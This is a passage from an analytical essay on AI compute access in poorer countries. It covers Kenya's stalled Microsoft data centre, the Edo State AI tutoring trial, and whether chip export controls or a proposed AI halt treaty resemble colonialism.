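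Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that he told local leaders that turning on that one data centre would mean cutting off half the country. He was describing the full project, a gigawatt, which is a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts and about 40% of its record peak demand. But the gigawatt was a long-term goal, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* gives the first phase as 100 megawatts, about 4% of peak demand. That is a lot for one customer, but supplying it wouldn't mean cutting off half of Kenya. Ruto was also using the project to defend an unpopular plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, a year before he faces an election.

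Money looks like the more immediate obstacle. Microsoft wanted Kenya's government to guarantee annual payments for computing capacity, and the government wouldn't commit, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. Kenya's technology ministry asked the Treasury for funding and didn't get it. The Treasury had a decent reason to hesitate, since the guarantee would have obliged taxpayers to pay a foreign company for computing that Kenyans might not use. SAIIA says Kenya suspended the project, while John Tanui, an official at the information ministry, says it is still under discussion.

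The first phase alone would have been large for Africa. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the phase's 100 megawatts could supply about 71,000 of them, roughly double the number that Zibi's estimate implies for the whole continent. At $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost $2.2 billion, so the $1 billion that Microsoft and G42 announced would not have paid for enough chips to use even the first phase's full capacity.

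None of these accounts mentions an American export licence as the problem. Washington did shape the project by pressing G42 to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested in the company. But looser chip rules wouldn't have given Kenya more electricity or persuaded its Treasury to sign. A training cap wouldn't have stopped the project either, since the centre was meant to provide cloud services. A cap could begin to constrain Kenya within a few years, though. Ruto wants 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity by 2030, and a country with that much power might reach a quota that had seemed generous when it was set.

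Kenya's power supply is also unreliable. Customers have almost four power cuts a month, against a regulator's target of about two, according to Khusoko, a Kenyan business news site. A data centre can buy generators, but that makes its computing more expensive. Nxtra, the data-centre business of the telecoms company Airtel, is still building a smaller, 44-megawatt centre outside Nairobi. A Greek firm has also proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, iAfrica reports.

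Finance also limits what other governments can do. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. He thinks they can still gain by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI. SAIIA instead wants African and other BRICS countries to pool their money for shared computing centres, perhaps through the New Development Bank. Grigorian's proposal would help a Ghanaian bank use a model, while SAIIA's would give Ghana some control over the computers it runs on.

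There is less evidence on skills. In Kenya, Microsoft's training programmes have progressed faster than its data centre, which suggests that skills are at least easier to build. South Africa showed the need for them in April 2026, when its communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. The department had used AI to write the draft and had not checked the results.

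On this evidence, a shortage of chips holds back the few companies in poorer countries that want to train large models, while most people there who want to use one are held back by other shortages. Critics of export controls are therefore right that the controls hold back a start-up in Bengaluru that needs 50,000 H100s, but lifting every control would do very little for a school in rural Kenya that wants to use a model.

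### The Edo tutoring trial

Opponents of a slowdown say that it would deprive poorer countries of improvements to schools and health care. An opinion article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny argues that the poorest people would bear a large part of the burden of slowing AI. It cites an experiment in Edo State, Nigeria, where it says pupils learned as much in six weeks with an AI tutor as in one and a half to two years of ordinary school.

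De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran that trial for the World Bank and reported it in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. They invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, from nine public schools in Benin City that had computer labs. About half of the eligible pupils volunteered, and a lottery assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group.

In June and July 2024 the programme offered 12 after-school sessions of 90 minutes each. Pupils worked in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them a prompt on a topic from the English curriculum, with instructions for the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply supply answers. The pupils then asked their own questions while the teacher walked round and kept them on the subject. Teachers had three days of training.

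At the end, pupils who had won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. An effect of that size would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The effect on English, the main subject, was about 0.23. These pupils also scored 0.21 higher on their ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year's English. The median effect in trials of education programmes in poorer countries is about 0.10, so this is a good result.

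The result is less certain than the headline about two years of schooling suggests. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 additional hours of supervised English. A ministry deciding what to buy would need to know how pupils do in the same 18 hours with a teacher and a textbook. The comparison with years of school also reflects the schools as much as the tutor, because it implies that pupils normally learn very little in a year.

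Only about 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test, which could bias the result if weaker pupils dropped out of one group more than the other. The effect stays positive under a method that allows for this, but without Idia College, the school with a third of the sample, it falls by half, to 0.16, and is barely distinguishable from zero. On the other hand, some control pupils attended the sessions, which would make the measured effect too small. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) confirms that the team's code reproduces the published numbers, but only a second trial could show whether the effect recurs.

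De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of sessions would bring a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. They assume that every extra session would help as much as the ones they observed. Six weeks of data can't support that assumption, and few education programmes of any type have such large effects.

Pupils who already did well gained more, as did those from better-off homes. For some of the poorest pupils, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. Power cuts and internet failures interrupted the sessions, so a tutor of this kind is limited by the same shortages as the data centre in Olkaria, on a smaller scale.

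### Whether such uses need frontier models

GPT-4 was already more than a year old when the pupils in Benin City used it. Today's free models are considerably better. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch's index, against 126 for the original GPT-4, and took less than a quarter as much compute to train. Its roughly 120 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, fit on a single H100, which costs about $31,000. An education ministry could run a tutor on its own hardware, and the draft halt treaty wouldn't require it to register the chip.

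Nobody has run the Edo trial with gpt-oss-120b, and a model that scores well on technical tests may not teach well. In a Turkish study that De Simone and colleagues cite, pupils who used a chatbot as a crutch learned less in the long run, and results were better when the chatbot's instructions prevented that. In Ghana, an hour a week with an AI maths tutor on a messaging app raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations. How a school uses a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's rank.

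So the trial is a poor argument against a halt that lets people keep using existing models, because the pupils would still have their tutor and access to better ones. The trial would be a good argument against a treaty that made everyone delete models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, since that would include both GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b.

A rough calculation suggests that access can matter more than quality. Suppose today's tutor adds 0.23 standard deviations, the model of three years from now would add 0.33, and one pupil in ten can use a computer lab. A three-year halt would then lower the average gain across all the country's pupils by 0.01 standard deviations. Doubling the number of pupils with a lab would raise it by 0.023, using a model that already exists. The figure for the future model is a guess, and better models would matter more in a country where every school had a lab.

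The argument from delay is stronger when applied to future uses of AI. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. If a halt at 10^24 FLOP had begun in 2021, OpenAI couldn't have trained it, and the pupils in Benin City would have had no tutor of this kind in 2024. A halt today would similarly prevent uses nobody can yet describe. Some could help people who never use a computer. If a more capable model would have led to a better malaria vaccine, for example, villagers in Malawi would die because of a ten-year delay, whatever hardware their country had. The draft treaty's exceptions for medical technology would reduce this loss only if its council granted them quickly.

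During a halt of two or three years, most poorer countries could probably gain more by using existing AI more widely than they would lose by waiting for better models, because so many of their schools and clinics don't use any AI yet. Over 20 years, the loss from waiting could be enormous if the better models were safe.

The draft treaty restricts research into better AI chips, which could also hurt people who don't build frontier models. Since 2023, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year. If that continued for five years, the same budget would buy about seven times as much. The restrictions could instead hold the price of computing power near today's level, which a Kenyan school can afford much less easily than Google. A treaty could avoid some of this harm by allowing chips that run models cheaply but are hard to join into a large training cluster,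 similar to the hardware cap that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

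## Where the comparison with colonial extraction fits and where it fails

Between 1885 and 1908 King Leopold II of Belgium grew rich by forcing Congolese villagers to collect wild rubber, and his soldiers took hostages and killed people in villages that delivered too little. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework proposed to deny Congo advanced chips. By colonial extraction people mostly mean taking things from a place, and the Framework would have taken nothing out of Congo, though it might well have hurt the Congolese.

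### Taking and withholding

A loss is harder to prove when something is withheld than when it is taken. A village whose rubber was taken lost it no matter how the villagers would have used it. A company in Kinshasa that can't import 20,000 H100s has lost something only if it could have paid for them and found the 28 megawatts to run them. Anyone who says that a chip rule holds a country back therefore has to describe what would have happened without the rule.

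Critics can answer that taking materials and labour and withholding chips and models are parts of the same trade. Congo's tantalum is sold cheaply, and so is the work of data labellers in Nairobi. The chips and models that companies make with them come back at a high price, or not at all if the US government refuses a licence. The argument is a good one when applied to Congo and Kenya, but much weaker for Nicaragua, which was also in the Framework's bottom tier and supplies little that AI companies need.

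Colonial governments also usually wanted to sell to the places they controlled. Britain fought the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 partly to make China accept more trade, and it turned India into a captive market for Lancashire cloth. Export controls restrict sales, so the Lancashire mill owners are a closer match for Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to nearly everyone, than for the officials who enforce the controls.

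Data differs from rubber and land because a company can copy it without removing it. If a company copied Te Hiku Media's recordings of Māori speech, Te Hiku would still have them, whereas a farmer loses the field when a settler fences it off. Te Hiku could still lose customers for its own transcription tool and control over the language. A court could remedy some of these losses by ordering the company to delete its copy or pay. Chips are more like land because a chip in Virginia can't also be in Accra, but the company using that chip didn't take it from Accra.

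A halt could reduce the extraction that the critics condemn. New frontier models need more labels, chips and electricity, so forbidding them should lower demand for all three, though perhaps not by much. The draft halt treaty would let companies keep improving their old models in small runs, so they would still need some labellers. They could also use their training chips to run those models. The treaty's restrictions on better chips would keep older, less efficient ones in service for longer, so each answer would take more electricity than it would on newer ones. Phones and cars would also still need tantalum. A halt would probably slow the growth in demand without reversing it.

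### Two scholarly objections

Some scholars of colonialism object to loose uses of its vocabulary. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, were writing about American education, where conference speakers had begun calling for "decolonized" schools and research methods. They insist that decolonization means giving Indigenous peoples back their land and that the word has no synonym. In their view, people who use it for any worthy reform can feel innocent while continuing to live on land that settlers took. They call one version of this habit "colonial equivocation", in which very different groups all describe themselves as colonised and so nobody has to admit to being a settler.

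Tuck and Yang's warning applies to AI, although they weren't discussing it. In Caucaia, in north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé people have opposed a data centre for TikTok on what they say is their traditional territory. A Brazilian minister could call the country a digital colony of Silicon Valley while welcoming that project. By Tuck and Yang's standard, neither a chip ban nor a free supply of chips would decolonise Caucaia, because neither returns land.

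Parts of Tuck and Yang's "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" are more compatible with the AI critics' comparison. The paper describes an "external colonialism" that removes plants, minerals and people to enrich the coloniser, and its present-day examples include minerals for high-tech devices. Tuck and Yang also think that where a foreign power exploited a country without settling it, decolonization could include seizing some of the wealth. On that reasoning, a Congolese demand for a share of the chips could be decolonial in a literal sense, but the same demand from the government of New Zealand, a settler state, would not be.

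Segura and Waisbord (2019), two scholars of Latin American media, raise the second objection in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*. They doubt that "data colonialism" describes a region where many people produce hardly any data. In 2015, only 54.4% of Latin Americans used the internet and 43.4% of households had a connection. Segura and Waisbord argue that if companies and governments had been determined to collect everyone's data, they would have connected more people. Instead, companies choose the people they can profit from and ignore the rest. The region's governments also never built large systems for collecting information about their citizens, as the United States did, so companies there had less to build on.

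Exclusion explains the shortage of chips in poorer countries better than data colonialism does. The cloud companies in Lehdonvirta and colleagues' census had no AI chips for rent in any low-income country. American rules didn't keep them out of most of those countries. They probably expected too few paying customers there. Segura and Waisbord treat exclusion as a form of marginalisation in its own right, and a critic of export controls could do the same without having to prove extraction.

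Segura and Waisbord also argue that "colonialism is unthinkable without violence" and that technology companies have no standing armies or slaves. Couldry and Mejias had compared digital platforms' terms of service to the Requerimiento, a text that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people in the Americas. It demanded that they submit to the Church and the Crown or face war and enslavement, and most listeners couldn't understand the language. Someone who rejects Facebook's terms only has to do without Facebook. Segura and Waisbord find the comparison far-fetched and prefer terms such as "data extractivism".

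If violence is the test, the draft halt treaty is closer to colonialism than Facebook is, because it would let members bomb a data centre. But the treaty rules out annexing territory or taking resources, the usual purposes of colonial violence. American export controls rely on licences, fines and prison sentences.

### Couldry and Mejias's reply

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, answered both of Segura and Waisbord's complaints. They accepted that data collection spreads unevenly. But they pointed out that China became a heavily datafied society in less than half a century, and that American companies were working to bring more people online and offering machine learning to welfare agencies in Latin America. Companies may therefore ignore poor people only until reaching them becomes cheap enough.

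Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias conceded that physical force plays a smaller part today. But they replied that colonial rulers had also moved from open violence to other methods, such as laws and supposedly scientific surveys, so the lack of violence shows only that dispossession can take several forms. *The Costs of Connection*, their 2019 book, had already said that the comparison was with colonialism's "enduring function", not its contents or form. In an LSE blog post, they describe that function as "to extract, to dispossess".

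The book's answer to Tuck and Yang is less convincing. It quotes them as saying that colonization "is not an approximation of other experiences of oppression", and replies that data colonialism isn't an approximation either. But Tuck and Yang wrote that sentence about *de*colonization. They were objecting to people who claim to decolonize without returning any land, and a theory about how companies take data doesn't address that objection.

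If Couldry and Mejias are right to define colonialism by its function in their defence of data colonialism, it is harder to call an export control colonial. A government that stops Nvidia from selling chips to Sudan doesn't acquire any Sudanese resource, and neither do governments that forbid a training run by treaty. Couldry and Mejias haven't said this, but it follows from their definition.

A critic could still use another part of their reply, where they write that at the core of colonialism was a particular vision of the world's resources. A few people treated that vision as universal and used it to justify their claims. Advocates of a halt say they speak for all of humanity. If a few institutes and governments decide what counts as a danger to everyone, and dismiss those who rank the dangers differently, they partly repeat that pattern. But this is a criticism of how the advocates reach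 their decisions, and it would be much weaker if Kenyan and Indian scientists examined the evidence and agreed with them.

Couldry and Mejias also cite the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who calls it a "pitfall" to treat every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial. He thinks this portrays formerly colonised countries as victims who never act for themselves. Denmark also depends on American chips, but few people would call it an American colony for that reason.

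### Dependence and unequal treaties

Dependence on decisions made elsewhere does carry over from colonial history. Couldry and Mejias call subjection to external powers central to historic colonialism, and a country can experience that without losing any land or minerals. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* observes that training runs, users' queries and export licences all pass through a few companies and governments, which can therefore watch what others do and cut them off.

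New controls could weaken the protection that comes from owning AI chips instead of renting them. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, describes proposals to build mechanisms into AI chips that would let an outside party monitor how much an owner uses them and for what, and restrict that use. In April 2026 the US Congress was considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. A hospital in Lusaka could then own its chips and still depend on the US government. The same monitoring could help verify a halt treaty without on-site inspections, so it would matter a great deal who receives the data and who can switch a chip off.

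Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, recommending that the United States and its partners add compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and limits on which queries people can run and at what scale. These measures are aimed at America's adversaries, above all China. But a cloud company can't tell a Chinese front company from a Zambian start-up without checking both, so Zambians would have to satisfy rules that their government had no part in making.

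Dependent countries today have one way out that colonies rarely had. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the Framework did not restrict open-weight models, which gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to them. The paper predicted that these countries would drift slowly away from American control rather than openly revolt.

The unequal treaties of the nineteenth century are a closer parallel to this kind of dependence than the seizure of land. After the Opium War, China had to hold its import duties to about 5% and didn't regain full control of them until around 1930. Japan accepted similar limits, which lasted until 1911. Both countries kept their own governments, but foreign powers controlled their tariffs, which mattered for building industry. Under the Framework, a government could double its chip quota by making commitments to the United States, which made no similar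 commitments about its own chips. That bargain was also unequal, but it was far milder because it wasn't imposed by military force.

A halt treaty would also take control of an important policy away from governments, but the United States would lose that control too. The treaty would resemble the unequal treaties mainly if a weak state signed only to keep its access to chips.

*Critical data studies with Latin America* (Valente and Grohmann, 2024) argues for moving beyond data colonialism altogether, partly with the help of dependency theory. Latin American economists and sociologists developed that theory in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why countries that exported raw materials and imported manufactured goods stayed poor after independence. It suits compute quite well because it doesn't require an empire or even deliberate wrongdoing, and it explains why Chile can host dozens of data centres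 and still have little say over what they run. It also leads its followers to question whether every country should develop along the same path, which is relevant to the most popular alternative to the colonial comparison.

### The ladder and the iron mills

The German economist Friedrich List complained in 1841 that Britain had risen behind tariffs and then urged free trade on everyone else so that nobody could climb up after it. The Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang revived this complaint in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), arguing that rich countries press poorer ones to open their markets and adopt strong patent laws, policies they had not followed while developing. In 1875, for example, the United States charged average tariffs of 40% to 50% on manufactured imports. Chang blames this pressure on an "official history of capitalism" in which Britain beat interventionist France through free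 markets and then led the world to free trade.

Economists dispute whether tariffs caused the growth. In *A Quantitative Failure*, Macdonald (2025) criticizes Chang's case for protection. The economic historian Douglas Irwin, reviewing Chang's book *Kicking Away the Ladder*, objected that Chang had looked only at countries that became rich and not at those that used similar policies and stayed poor. The complaint about hypocrisy doesn't depend on who is right, because it is unfair to forbid others a policy you used yourself, even if it helped you less than you think.

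Friedrich List's image of kicking away the ladder fits a compute cap better than a chip ban. OpenAI trained GPT-4 without asking anyone's permission, and under the draft halt treaty a company in Bengaluru couldn't train a model with a tenth as much compute. But the Britain List described kept its own factories running while it preached free trade to the Germans, whereas the treaty would stop OpenAI as well. The comparison also works only if the top of the ladder is a good place to be. Supporters of a halt deny that it is, and Karen Hao, who advises other countries against the climb, would deny it too.

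List argued that governments should protect young industries from foreign competition until they could compete without help. By keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, American export controls have given Huawei something like this protection, without Beijing having to impose a tariff. In the meantime, Chinese companies have to make do with slower and scarcer chips. Kenya has no chipmaker to protect, so the same ban would restrict its access to chips without helping a domestic industry.

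Britain's laws on colonial manufacturing are a more literal comparison. The Iron Act of 1750 let American colonists send raw iron to Britain free of duty but banned them from building new mills for rolling it or furnaces for making steel, though existing mills could keep operating. Ironmasters in Sheffield faced no such limits. Other laws stopped the colonies from exporting woollen cloth and hats. Parliament wanted the colonists to supply materials and buy finished goods.

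The Framework's quotas resemble these laws more than any other compute rule does. A country in the middle tier could buy American cloud services freely and host American data centres, but its own companies needed the American government's permission to build large ones. The quotas were less severe than the colonial laws, since the ceiling was generous for most of the countries concerned and the American government had no power over what they made with chips from anyone else. A uniform halt is a poor match for the Iron Act. The draft treaty would also spare what already exists, but a uniform halt would bind the countries imposing it, whereas the Act restricted only the colonies.

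The controls on China closely resemble another set of British rules. From 1719 Britain punished people who recruited skilled craftsmen to work abroad, and from 1750 it banned exports of textile tools and machinery. These rules were meant to keep British methods from competitors, including France and later the independent United States. The American rules of October 2022 similarly cover chipmaking machines as well as chips, and they restrict Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. When the British ban kept a spinning frame from a French manufacturer, one power was trying to stay ahead of another, and people don't usually call that colonial.

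Britain's bans on the emigration of craftsmen and the export of machinery didn't work for long. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to New York in disguise. Within a few years he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament let craftsmen leave freely in the 1820s and lifted the machinery ban in the 1840s. An extreme ultraviolet machine is much harder to reproduce from memory than a spinning frame, so the American controls may last longer.

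None of these comparisons is very relevant to a reporting threshold, because an ironmaster who only had to report his steel output to Parliament would have had little to complain about.

### China, the Gulf states and Congo

China brought a case against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, accusing Washington of using security rules to protect its commercial lead. The complaint has some emotional force in China because of the country's history with unequal treaties. But China also has the power to exclude others. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a ban it suspended a year later. Withholding a strategic material can't be colonial in itself, because that would make China's ban an act of colonisation against the United States.

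China also creates dependence elsewhere. Xi Jinping told a Politburo session in April 2025 that China should help countries of the Global South improve their technology. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI systems to reshape policing, schools and courts in much of the world, which would give great power to the countries that supply them. Carnegie writes from the standpoint of American interests, but its reasoning applies equally to American suppliers. A buyer such as Malaysia depends on China much less if it downloads an open-weight Chinese model than if it rents a cloud service run from Shenzhen. Tuck and Yang note that communist states have also been settler empires and give Chinese rule in Tibet as an example.

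The colonial comparison fits the Gulf states badly because they are rich. The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips for rent in the 2023 census, and that year the American government began to require licences for chip sales to the country. The Emirates then bargained with Washington, and in May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, about nine times Guy Zibi's figure for Africa's live data-centre capacity. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. These chips are at least twice as fast as an H100, so a full purchase by either company would have exceeded the quota of 50,000 H100s that the Framework had set for a whole country.

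Washington had pressed G42 to loosen its ties with China as a condition of this access. This closely resembles Britain's demand in 1892, when the rulers of the same coast promised to make no agreements with any other power. But Britain controlled the sea in 1892, while Abu Dhabi today has money that American companies want and could have turned to China instead. G42 was also Microsoft's partner in the Olkaria project, so an Emirati company subject to American conditions would have been part-owner of the data centre that Kenya's government relied on. A theory with one coloniser and one colony doesn't describe G42's position well. Wealth and bargaining power explain the Emirates' treatment better than their colonial past does, since Kenya was also under British rule and got far less favourable terms.

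The comparison fits Congo best. Leopold II extracted rubber there, and during the Second World War the Shinkolobwe mine, then under Belgian rule, supplied much of the uranium for the first American atomic bombs. Segura and Waisbord find no colonial violence in data collection, but it is still present in Congolese mining. In April 2024 the rebel group M23, which UN experts say Rwanda supports, captured the area around Rubaya, whose mines produce roughly 15% of the world's tantalum. The experts reported that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes on the trade. Yet AI companies are only some of the buyers, and a halt to larger models wouldn't end M23's control of the area.

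Congo also shows that a supplier can withhold its minerals. It mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, most of which goes into batteries. In February 2025 its government suspended cobalt exports to raise the price, and that October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled. Congo may not be able to do the same with tantalum, because buyers have more alternatives and smugglers can easily carry it across the border. But the cobalt restrictions make the government look less like a passive victim, a portrayal Casilli objects to, and they are one more case of a poorer country using export limits as a tool.

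A Congolese miner would benefit most from rules about wages, safety and who controls the mine. Lifting the chip controls would not help him directly, and a halt would probably change his life very little unless superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear.

### Four tests for compute limits

*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes a more systematic way to make such judgements. It asks of any AI arrangement who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in the standards, and whether poorer countries gain the capacity to build things themselves. The table below uses the questions about voice and benefits, and adds whether each policy takes something or withholds it. The halt column describes the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's website.

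| | Reporting threshold | Export control | Halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is taken | Information about large training runs and safety tests | No resources, though some buyers give up other suppliers to get a licence | No minerals, labour or data, but states lose some control over their chips and research |
| What is withheld | Nothing, unless the threshold becomes a cap | Advanced chips and sometimes models, from named countries or everyone abroad | More powerful models from everyone, and new chips from states that stay out |
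| Who decides | The government that sets it, even when foreign companies must comply | Mainly Washington, with help from allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | Member states with one vote each, and a council with five permanent seats. Washington and Beijing would probably settle the text first |
| Who benefits | The public if tests catch dangers, and large companies that can afford the paperwork | The United States if its lead lasts, and protected rivals such as Huawei. Others gain if the controls prevent misuse | Everyone if superintelligence would be deadly. If not, mostly the owners of today's best models |
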